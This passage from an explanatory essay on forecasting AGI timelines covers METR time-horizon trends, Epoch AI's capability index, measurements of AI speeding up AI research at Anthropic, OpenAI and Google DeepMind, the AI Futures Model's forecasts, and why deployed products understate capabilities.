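The doubling time over the whole period since 2019 was still 196 days, or six to seven months. It was 131 days, just over four months, since 2023 and only 89 days since 2024. The four-month figure applies to the more recent models, though news reports sometimes give it as METR's original finding.

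Some of the increase in speed came from changing the tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for GPT-4 and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, so the measured growth between them is faster. METR thinks the new set is better but acknowledges that its mix of difficulty is probably slightly different.

By early 2026 the best models were completing most of METR's test tasks. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* (Fox) gives a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new version of the tests with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can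 complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

### A date for a month's work

An accounting firm would want better than even odds, so the 80% horizon is more useful to extrapolate. In Todd's comparison of forecasts with results, the 80% horizon reaches three hours in April 2026. Getting from a horizon of H hours to a target of L hours takes log₂(L/H) doublings, so going from 3.1 hours in May 2026 to a working month of 167 hours would take 5.75 doublings. That would take 23 months, until April 2028, if the horizon doubles every four months, or 40 months, until September 2029, if it doubles every seven.

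| Target for the 80% horizon | Doublings | At 89 days each | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 3.7 | April 2027 | August 2027 | July 2028 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 5.75 | October 2027 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | August 2028 | June 2029 | October 2031 |

Forecasters can mean different things by a week or a month. If the seven-month trend continues, Fox expects AI to manage tasks lasting a week in 2028, a month in 2029 and a year in 2031. Those dates match the trend only if a week means all 168 hours, so Fox's "week" corresponds to the working month in the table.

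An error in the starting point has a fairly small effect on the forecast. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the forecast by about five months at the four-month rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

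The same arithmetic applies to the objection that METR's human testers are slow because they have never seen the software before. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, suggests that an employee who knew it well might need only a tenth of the time for some tasks. Dividing every horizon by ten would delay the forecast by 3.3 doublings, or 13 months. Because a constant error adds only a fixed delay, a forecast of 2028 would move to 2050 only if growth slowed or the error grew as AI improved.

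### Pooling many benchmarks

METR's tasks cover only a few kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines the results of standard AI tests, or benchmarks (40 of them, according to Wiblin), into a single scale.

The index adapts a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has an ability θ, and each benchmark has a difficulty b and a slope a, which measures how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. The model's expected score is

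1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the scores at once. If two models were tested on different benchmarks, it can still compare them through other models that were tested on both. Once every new model gets nearly full marks on a benchmark, only the harder benchmarks still distinguish them. METR's curve has the same mathematical form, but METR sets a task's difficulty by how long a person needs to do it, whereas Epoch AI estimates difficulty from the models' scores.

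However, the units mean nothing outside the index. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but nobody can say what score an accountant would get. A high score doesn't guarantee good work either. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models at the top of the index fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

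### A test for acceleration

Two or three lucky results can make a trend look as if it is speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for this by comparing how well different curves predicted held-back results.

The researchers used four measures: the Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. They fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, which means a constant rate of progress, and the steepest was a hyperbola. They fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, measured how badly it predicted the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the process. A very flexible curve that bends through every past point gains little in this test, because it tends to predict new results badly.

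Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. On these, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" (or "thinking") models, which first appeared in September 2024. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no detectable acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts at working code and no outside tools. It also had only about a year of results from before the change, which makes a break hard to detect.

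The three results aren't independent, since all three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics. The test also doesn't show what kind of acceleration took place. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well as two straight lines, which imply a single change to a faster but steady rate. Those curves would give much earlier dates for AGI.

The statistician William Fithian offers a reason to discount some of the speed-up in METR's data. His paper *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, while longer tasks got steadily harder. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours,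 though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which would have made progress look faster than it was. But the horizon has kept doubling about every four months since then, so this can't explain all of the speed-up.

### Work that a computer can't score

The most common objection to these trends is that they describe the work AI is best at. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check the answer, so the tests that are easiest to score resemble the tasks that are easiest to train for. AI companies have also put more effort into programming than any other skill.

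METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for the same pattern in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons had grown exponentially there too, although at very different levels and on weaker data. This is a fair reply to the claim that only programming is improving, but a weaker one to the objection about scoring, because researchers can measure a trend only on tasks they can score.

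AI models do worse when people judge their work than when automatic tests do. A summary in METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks in the November update that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, but METR rated the newer models' designs as borderline, up from clearly inadequate a year before. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

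In an accounting firm, reconciling two ledgers resembles METR's tasks, and advising an owner whether to sell the business resembles the judgment tasks. We have a measured trend for the first kind of work and hardly any for the second. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that extrapolated 80% horizons are already 33 to 41 times as long as those on real work inside OpenAI and Google. If the gap stayed at 33 times, it would delay a forecast by about 20 months, assuming horizons double every four months. Naam thinks the gap is growing, in which case no fixed delay would correct for it.

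### Too few long tasks

The measurements are least certain for the best models, whose results matter most to a forecast. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those; the times for the other 26 were estimates. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, METR could no longer put a firm upper limit on the model's ability. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

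The trend is more reliable than any one point on it, because it draws on many models over several years and random errors tend to cancel out. Systematic errors don't cancel out, and ErnestScribbler names a possible one that he could not test. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and both the horizons and the doubling time would be wrong.

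Adding harder tasks only postpones the problem. At the four-month rate, a set whose longest task takes a month would stay useful for only about eight months longer than one that stops at a week. Timing professionals on tasks that take months would also be slow and expensive, and a model that could do the work might be out of date before METR had finished.

### No known finish line

If the 80% horizon reaches a working month in April 2028, an AI could do many software projects that take a skilled person a month, but we couldn't infer that it was AGI. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate every job, because real jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no computer can score.

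Forecasters use judgment to decide what horizon a milestone requires. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The cut removed 1.6 doublings from his forecast, or about six months if the horizon doubles every four months. An automated coder would replace only a company's programmers, so it would fall short of AGI.

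Fox suggests that a one-year horizon might be enough for any task in the same field, because people might be able to divide larger projects into year-long pieces. But dividing a project well takes judgment, and the argument doesn't cover other fields. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several factors of ten, so AI could handle year-long software projects and still fail at a negotiation that takes an afternoon.

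While growth stays exponential, the choice of threshold has fairly little effect on the date. Requiring a task horizon of ten working years instead of one would add only 3.3 doublings, or 13 months. The greater uncertainty is whether longer horizons lead to AGI at all, since a skill that models can't learn by current methods might be missing at every horizon.

### Reasons for the curve to steepen

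A simple model of mistakes suggests why horizons might grow faster than exponentially. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of a task. It will complete a 69-hour task half the time. If the chance falls to 0.5%, it will complete a 138-hour task half the time, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. An AI that learned to notice and repair all its mistakes could complete tasks of any length.

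Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a related argument. Many forecasters think that once AI can plan projects that last several weeks, it should soon manage projects that last several months. A reader objected that people don't develop this way, since a junior programmer who can build one large feature alone is still far from able to plan and lead the whole product. The objection is plausible, because longer projects seem to require new skills as well as fewer mistakes.

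AI could also make capabilities improve faster by speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities there had been improving about twice as fast as in the year before. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if such gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

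In the 2025 paper, an exponential curve fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, because horizons have not begun to level off. Without a slowdown in the data, small changes in the early points would move the predicted ceiling enormously, so we can't tell from the fit whether a ceiling is close.

### Limits on money and chips

Companies can't keep increasing computing power at the present rate for long. Wiblin estimates AI capital spending at about $600 billion in 2026. If it doubled every year, it would reach $9.6 trillion in 2030, nearly a tenth of the world's current annual output. He also reports that the computing power available for AI triples each year, while the number of machines that print the most advanced chips grows by only about 20%. Companies can make up the difference for a while by improving chips and devoting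 a larger share of chip production to AI. By July 2026, renting an AI chip from 2022 cost 50% more than in December, which suggests that demand already exceeded supply.

The companies may also run out of progress that takes little extra computing power. While reinforcement learning takes 1% of the computing power used in training, a company can do ten times as much of it and raise the total by only 9%. Once it takes half, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. If reinforcement learning caused the faster trend since 2024, horizons should grow more slowly again as its share rises. METR's November update shows no sign of that yet. Wiblin also thinks that using more computation on each answer, another possible source of temporary gains, contributed less than many people believed.

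Slower growth in computing power could delay the projected dates by years. Suppose every doubling of the horizon requires the same proportional increase in computing power. If computing power went from tripling each year to growing 30% a year, a four-month doubling time would become nearly 17 months, and the 5.75 doublings needed to reach a working month would take eight years instead of two. Better algorithms could make up for some of this, especially if AI helps to find them, but researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms.

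The timing of the slowdown matters as much as its size. If the four-month rate lasted until 2030, the 80% horizon would pass a working year before computing growth slowed. If the slowdown came in 2027, the horizon would not yet have reached a month. A forecaster who expects the limits to take effect around 2030 should therefore give AGI a higher chance of arriving in each of the next few years than in each year of the following decade, but still leave a substantial chance that it arrives much later.

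## Measuring whether AI speeds up AI research

AI that helps researchers find better algorithms could offset slower growth in computing power. People have used earlier technologies to improve those same technologies. Machinists used lathes to make better lathes, and engineers use computers to design computer chips, but in both cases people supplied the ideas. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes AI that could also supply the ideas, by designing and developing its own successor without human involvement. AI researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Anthropic wrote that it had not happened yet and was not inevitable.

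Economic history can tell us little about how fast such a technology would improve, since no electric motor ever designed a better one.

### When a speed-up feeds itself

AI can speed up research without starting a runaway process. If it makes researchers twice as productive and their productivity then levels off, progress is faster but steady. Progress keeps accelerating only if each gain in capability raises research output by more than it raises the difficulty of the next gain.

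Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into three stages, assuming that computing power stays fixed. More capable AI does more research labor, more labor adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The middle stage is weaker than it looks, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A common simplification treats the two as equally important:

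research effort = √(labor × computing power).

Suppose the first gain in capability takes 12 months, and each further gain of the same size takes twice the effort of the one before. The table compares two cases, one in which each gain multiplies research labor by 9 and one in which each gain multiplies it by 2.25.

| | Labor grows 9-fold with each gain | Labor grows 2.25-fold with each gain |
|---|---|---|
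| Growth in research effort | 3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Growth in difficulty | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| Time for the first gain | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second gain | 8 months | 16 months |
| Third gain | 5.3 months | 21 months |
| Fourth gain | 3.6 months | 28 months |

With 9-fold growth in labor, each gain takes two-thirds as long as the last. If that pattern continued, an unlimited number of gains would fit into 36 months, but something else, such as the time it takes to train a model, would eventually limit the pace.

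With 2.25-fold growth, progress slows down even though AI has multiplied research labor by more than 11 by the time work starts on the fourth gain. A real company would also be buying computers and hiring people, so its progress might not slow, but the acceleration would not sustain itself. We therefore need to know how quickly the remaining problems are getting harder, as well as how much more productive AI makes researchers.

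### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure the speed-up is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

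| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Current rate of improvement on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times; METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| The same comparison on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Results from other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
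| Result when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

Anthropic's models improved at 1.9 times the old rate, gaining nearly two years' worth of earlier progress in one year. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused this acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed when it began in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, but researchers described early signs that it might soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

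The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when other developers' models are included is harder to interpret. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

All these figures describe tasks with clear answers, so they don't show whether the models' judgment is improving any faster.

METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers. The public version leaves out estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

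Because of the redactions, outsiders can't check the 80% figure, though they can compare the index result with the public scores of Anthropic's models. The 80% figure matters more than the index result for the feedback loop, because a doubling that came mostly from something other than AI would give no reason to expect another doubling.

Bot Mutiny lists other limits on METR's independence that METR disclosed. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, and METR had not yet reached any conclusion about this. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also depends on companies' goodwill for future access.

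Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic publicly said in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In a private version of the same document, Anthropic acknowledged that the factor might exceed 2 overall, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress as a warning threshold if AI plausibly caused it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

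### A jump that may not repeat

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger suggests an explanation for the doubling that involves no feedback loop. OpenAI's scores on the public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI coding assistants for that, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's scores showed no similar change until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

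This would explain why the acceleration looks smaller when METR includes all developers, since progress in the other developers' models had already sped up. It also fits METR's view that causes other than AI contributed in late 2025. To reply, METR would have to rely on its 80% estimate for the current acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for that estimate.

Scores from unreleased models suggest that the faster pace has lasted, but don't show what caused it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that one sudden step at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate of progress, could explain the public models' scores. But adding the newer unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9, which is hard to explain by a single step. Either a feedback loop or the lasting switch to a faster, steady rate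 that nostalgebraist proposes would explain the increase.

The two explanations predict different rates of improvement in 2027. If Anthropic's pace changed only once, its models should keep improving at about twice the old rate, or more slowly as the gains from reinforcement learning run out. If AI caused most of the doubling and is still improving, the rate should exceed twice the old one and keep rising.

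### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

If AI has doubled the overall pace at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that, according to Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Her estimate has three steps:

1. Capability depends on training computation as well as algorithms. Growth in training computation has not sped up, so algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast as before. If they used to supply 60% of progress, for example, they must now improve about 2.7 times as fast, because 0.4 + 0.6 × 2.7 is about 2. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
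2. Better algorithms require experiments as well as labor. Under the square-root rule, with no extra computing power for experiments, labor must rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which gives 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labor. Her guess for late 2026 is about 10.

She compares this to researchers who live through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would have to divide and coordinate the work.

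Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up, which Cotra notes is close to her own figure. But her figure depends heavily on the square-root rule, so part of the agreement could be coincidence. If labor accounted for 70% of research effort and computing power for 30%, a 2.7-fold speed-up in algorithms would take about 4 times the labor instead of about 7.

People also find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research showing that answers to such surveys are often badly calibrated. Staff surveyed in April reported that AI made coding about 4 times as fast, on average. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Kokotajlo put the true figure at about 2 in August. A METR study from February found that AI made work only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast,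 though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part.

Counting code avoids the problem of self-reports but is an imperfect measure of productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic said this figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, since longer code isn't necessarily better.

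### Results from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI measures how much research its AI agents can do alone. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company looked at research tasks given to its agents that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated that the agents completed 46% of them in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

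If such tasks made up all of a researcher's work and the agents' 46% took no human time, the researcher would finish in 54% of the usual time, or about 1.9 times as fast. With the March figure, the same calculation gives 1.3. The real gain could be smaller, because people have to check the results and probably hand over the tasks that suit AI best. It could also be larger, because agents can run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

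The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but it could have used the same computers to serve paying customers, so it evidently thinks the AI's help is valuable. The company had said in September that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

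Google DeepMind looked for a speed-up and did not find a significant one. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the company's internal capability index rose at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. A new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

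In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He used the term for any AI that helps to build its successors. This doesn't necessarily contradict the October report, because AI could be contributing a growing share of the progress while other sources contribute less, leaving the total rate unchanged. But he gave no measurement, so the October index is better evidence of whether progress has sped up.

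The results from Anthropic and Google DeepMind may both be right. Anthropic may use AI more effectively, or it may have had its one-time jump more recently, as nostalgebraist suggests. Still, if having AI write most of the code were enough to double the pace of progress, Google DeepMind should have seen close to a doubling too.

### Choosing which ideas to try

AI researchers have far more ideas than they can test, so a large part of their skill is guessing which ones will work, often called research taste. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), tested something similar by giving AI models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for random guessing.

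With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score 55% or more about one time in six, so small differences between models mean little. There was also no sign of rapid improvement. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* describes a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

These results are some of the best evidence that AI still lacks an ability that research requires. But they concern safety proposals, where success is hard to define and the expert labels are opinions. Capabilities research usually has a clearer measure of success, so an AI with poor judgment could try a hundred ideas and keep the one that raises the score. This would take more computing power, since a researcher with good judgment might need only ten experiments.

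### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's computer model turns estimates like these into dates. It tracks effective compute, which combines training computation with gains from better algorithms. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need, and the model simulates when AI developers will reach that level. As AI takes over more coding and its research taste improves, simulated progress speeds up. Nobody knows the right inputs, so the forecasters run the model with many values and get a distribution of dates.

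At first they estimated the requirement for an automated coder from METR's time horizons, but they disliked having to guess what horizon would be enough. In August they added estimates based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers.

Uplift is their favorite, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives a simple version that anyone can check. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help, so they track uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at a constant rate. If the uplift today is u and an automated coder corresponds to 20, the number of doublings still needed is

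log₂(19 / (u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of 5 months. These imply 4.25 doublings over 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The other dates below use the same formula with different values, starting in mid-August 2026.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (top of the range in METR's February study) | August 2028 | May 2029 |
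| 2 (Kokotajlo's estimate) | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 (Anthropic's April survey) | June 2027 | September 2027 |

The shorter doubling time comes from Anthropic's surveys, after a correction for one unusually strong model. The dates are almost two years apart, mostly because forecasters disagree about how much AI already helps programmers, but none is later than 2029. A skeptic who expects a much later date has to argue that uplift will stop doubling, or that an automated coder needs abilities that uplift doesn't measure.

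### From 2029 to 2027 within a year

The model's developers moved their forecasts earlier in every update they published in 2026. An automated coder is an easier milestone than a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), so the November forecast was an even larger shift than the dates alone suggest.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
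| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues said they had adopted METR's new tests and now thought time horizons were doubling faster. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need. They also gave a little weight to the views of some AI company researchers they respected, who expected automated research even sooner.

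METR's assessment of Anthropic was the largest cause of the November change. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. He had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now Lifland and colleagues all thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35 to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) would follow before 2028. Both forecasts assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown.

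They reached these dates in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much uplift each point on the capabilities index brings | July or December 2027 |
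| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The straight-line method doesn't need a feedback loop. If AI's research taste keeps improving at the recent rate, it reaches the SAR level in 2027. TED-AI before 2028 is a much bolder forecast, since it leaves only months for SAR to automate every other kind of office work.

The methods give fairly similar dates, but they share most of their evidence. Nearly all depend on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's internal figures, so an error in either would affect several dates at once. The runs that pass the filter also usually rest on the assumption that AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. The TASTE results suggest that it did not, at least for safety research.

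Filtering also assumes that the model was basically right and that an unlikely run of it came true. When something happens that had less than a 4% chance under a model, the model may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion, and they warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors.

The measurement could be wrong too. Suppose someone fully trusted the August model and gave a speed-up of 1.7 or more a 4% chance, and that METR would report about a doubling 80% of the time if the speed-up were that large and 15% of the time if it were smaller. After reading the assessment, that person should raise the chance to 18%. The August model didn't deserve so much trust, and Mowshowitz points out that an Anthropic document from September had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. But other informed people had also expected much less.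 The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026.

### Objections to the 2027 dates

Researchers who work faster with AI still have to wait for experiments to run. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that AI can write and debug code in hours instead of days, but that testing an idea still takes computers, electricity and good data. If preparing an experiment takes four days and running it takes ten, AI that prepares experiments ten times as fast shortens the whole process from 14 days to 10.4, making it about 1.35 times as fast. Researchers can prepare more experiments in the time they save, but then they need more computers to run them.

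Davidson thinks METR's findings already rule out the strictest form of this argument. If computing power had set a hard limit on research, faster labor would have made little difference, because growth in computing power had not sped up. He still finds it plausible that computing power will hold research back later. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger models than companies can train today, although METR's failure to find bottlenecks counts against this.

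He now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he did before. But he is only moderately more confident that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence, and thinks it "could go either way". Even without that acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

Narayanan objects to using automated tasks as a measure of progress. Responding to Anthropic's chart of automation levels, he argues that people can delegate more and more tasks to AI without research as a whole becoming much faster. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code. These teams still need programmers and release new versions somewhat faster, but it is unclear whether users are much better off. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, leaving them the work between those tasks, which is hard to define but still essential.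 Research may also suffer if everyone relies on similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

Narayanan would expect Google DeepMind's steady progress, but not a doubling at Anthropic caused mostly by AI. His argument also depends on some research work remaining impossible to specify. In Anthropic's chart, the highest level of automation was still at zero, which fits his view but would also be true shortly before an SAR arrived.

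Mowshowitz agrees with Lifland and colleagues about the direction of progress but gives lower odds. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slows development, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to an SAR by the end of 2028. He thinks measurements of past progress are noisy, and that small differences in acceleration can change the date a great deal. In the earlier example of a feedback loop, if each gain raised research effort 2.5-fold instead of 3-fold, progress would still accelerate without limit on paper, but the whole series would take 60 months instead of 36.

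## What the narrowness of deployed systems shows

The AI on sale in late 2026 solves mathematical problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, yet it fails at most of the freelance projects in one careful test of paid work. Such failures don't show when AGI will arrive, though skeptics who argue from narrowness take them as a sign that it is far off. The products that people can try are also a misleading guide to what AI companies can build.

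### Why products are a poor guide

AI companies usually have stronger models than the ones they sell. In August 2026, OpenAI's best model on general sale was GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. GPT-6 Astra came out at the start of September and scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on how testers set it up. Because OpenAI tests its models before release, it almost certainly had a version of Astra running in August, when the public could see only Sol's score. This lag of weeks or months matters for a forecast about next year, but it can't explain a disagreement between forecasts of 2030 and 2060.

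Companies also make products narrower on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, which the company ran without the usual safeguards. The version on sale refuses to write such attacks. Claude Fable 5 refuses most questions in one genetics test because it does not answer advanced biology questions. An accounting firm may likewise find that its software won't give tax advice, only because the seller fears being sued.

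A snapshot also hides the rate of change. OpenAI released three leading models between April and September 2026, and their scores rose at very different speeds:

| Test | GPT-5.5 (April) | GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | GPT-6 Astra (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | 0.43% | 7.8% | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| AutomationBench (professional tasks using software tools) | 12.9% | 18.1% | 41.4% |
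| Agents' Last Exam (long professional tasks in 55 fields) | 46.9% | 53.6% | 59.3% |

In April, a skeptic could truthfully say that AI was hopeless at learning a new game, but by September that was no longer true. The score for long professional tasks started much higher but rose by only about 12 points, so a skeptic who cited those tasks in April could still reasonably cite them.

### Many narrow systems instead of one general one

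A collection of programs would count as AGI under Davidson's definition if together they could do virtually any mental task for no more money than a human would cost. The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the fullest case for this route in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects companies to build AI as a growing set of services, each for a limited job. The set as a whole would be general even if each service were narrow, because one of the services would build a new system whenever a task came up that no existing system could do.

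In an accounting firm, one program might read receipts, another match them to bank records, a third fill in the tax return and a fourth draft advice to the owner. The hard part is connecting their work, because someone has to notice when an odd payment in the bank records affects the tax return. Radiology shows how much this can matter, since hundreds of approved products together still can't do a radiologist's whole job.

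Drexler can reply that coordination is one more service. Language models already do some of it when they call other programs during a task. But since 2019 the industry has mostly trained single models to do many jobs. His argument shows that narrow parts don't rule out a general whole, but there is little evidence yet that companies will reach AGI by combining narrow parts.

### Lists of what AI can't do

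In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out that no chess program could play even at an amateur level. Two years later he lost a game to one. He protested, correctly, that he had only been describing the programs of the day. Every list of what AI systems can't do has the same weakness, because it describes only the systems that exist when it is written.

Recent lists have become outdated even faster. In 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson set household challenges for humanoid robots, including spreading peanut butter and using a key. He thought both would require a sense of force. Within months, robots from the company Physical Intelligence were doing these tasks using only cameras. Holson admits in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that he had "wildly underestimated what's possible".

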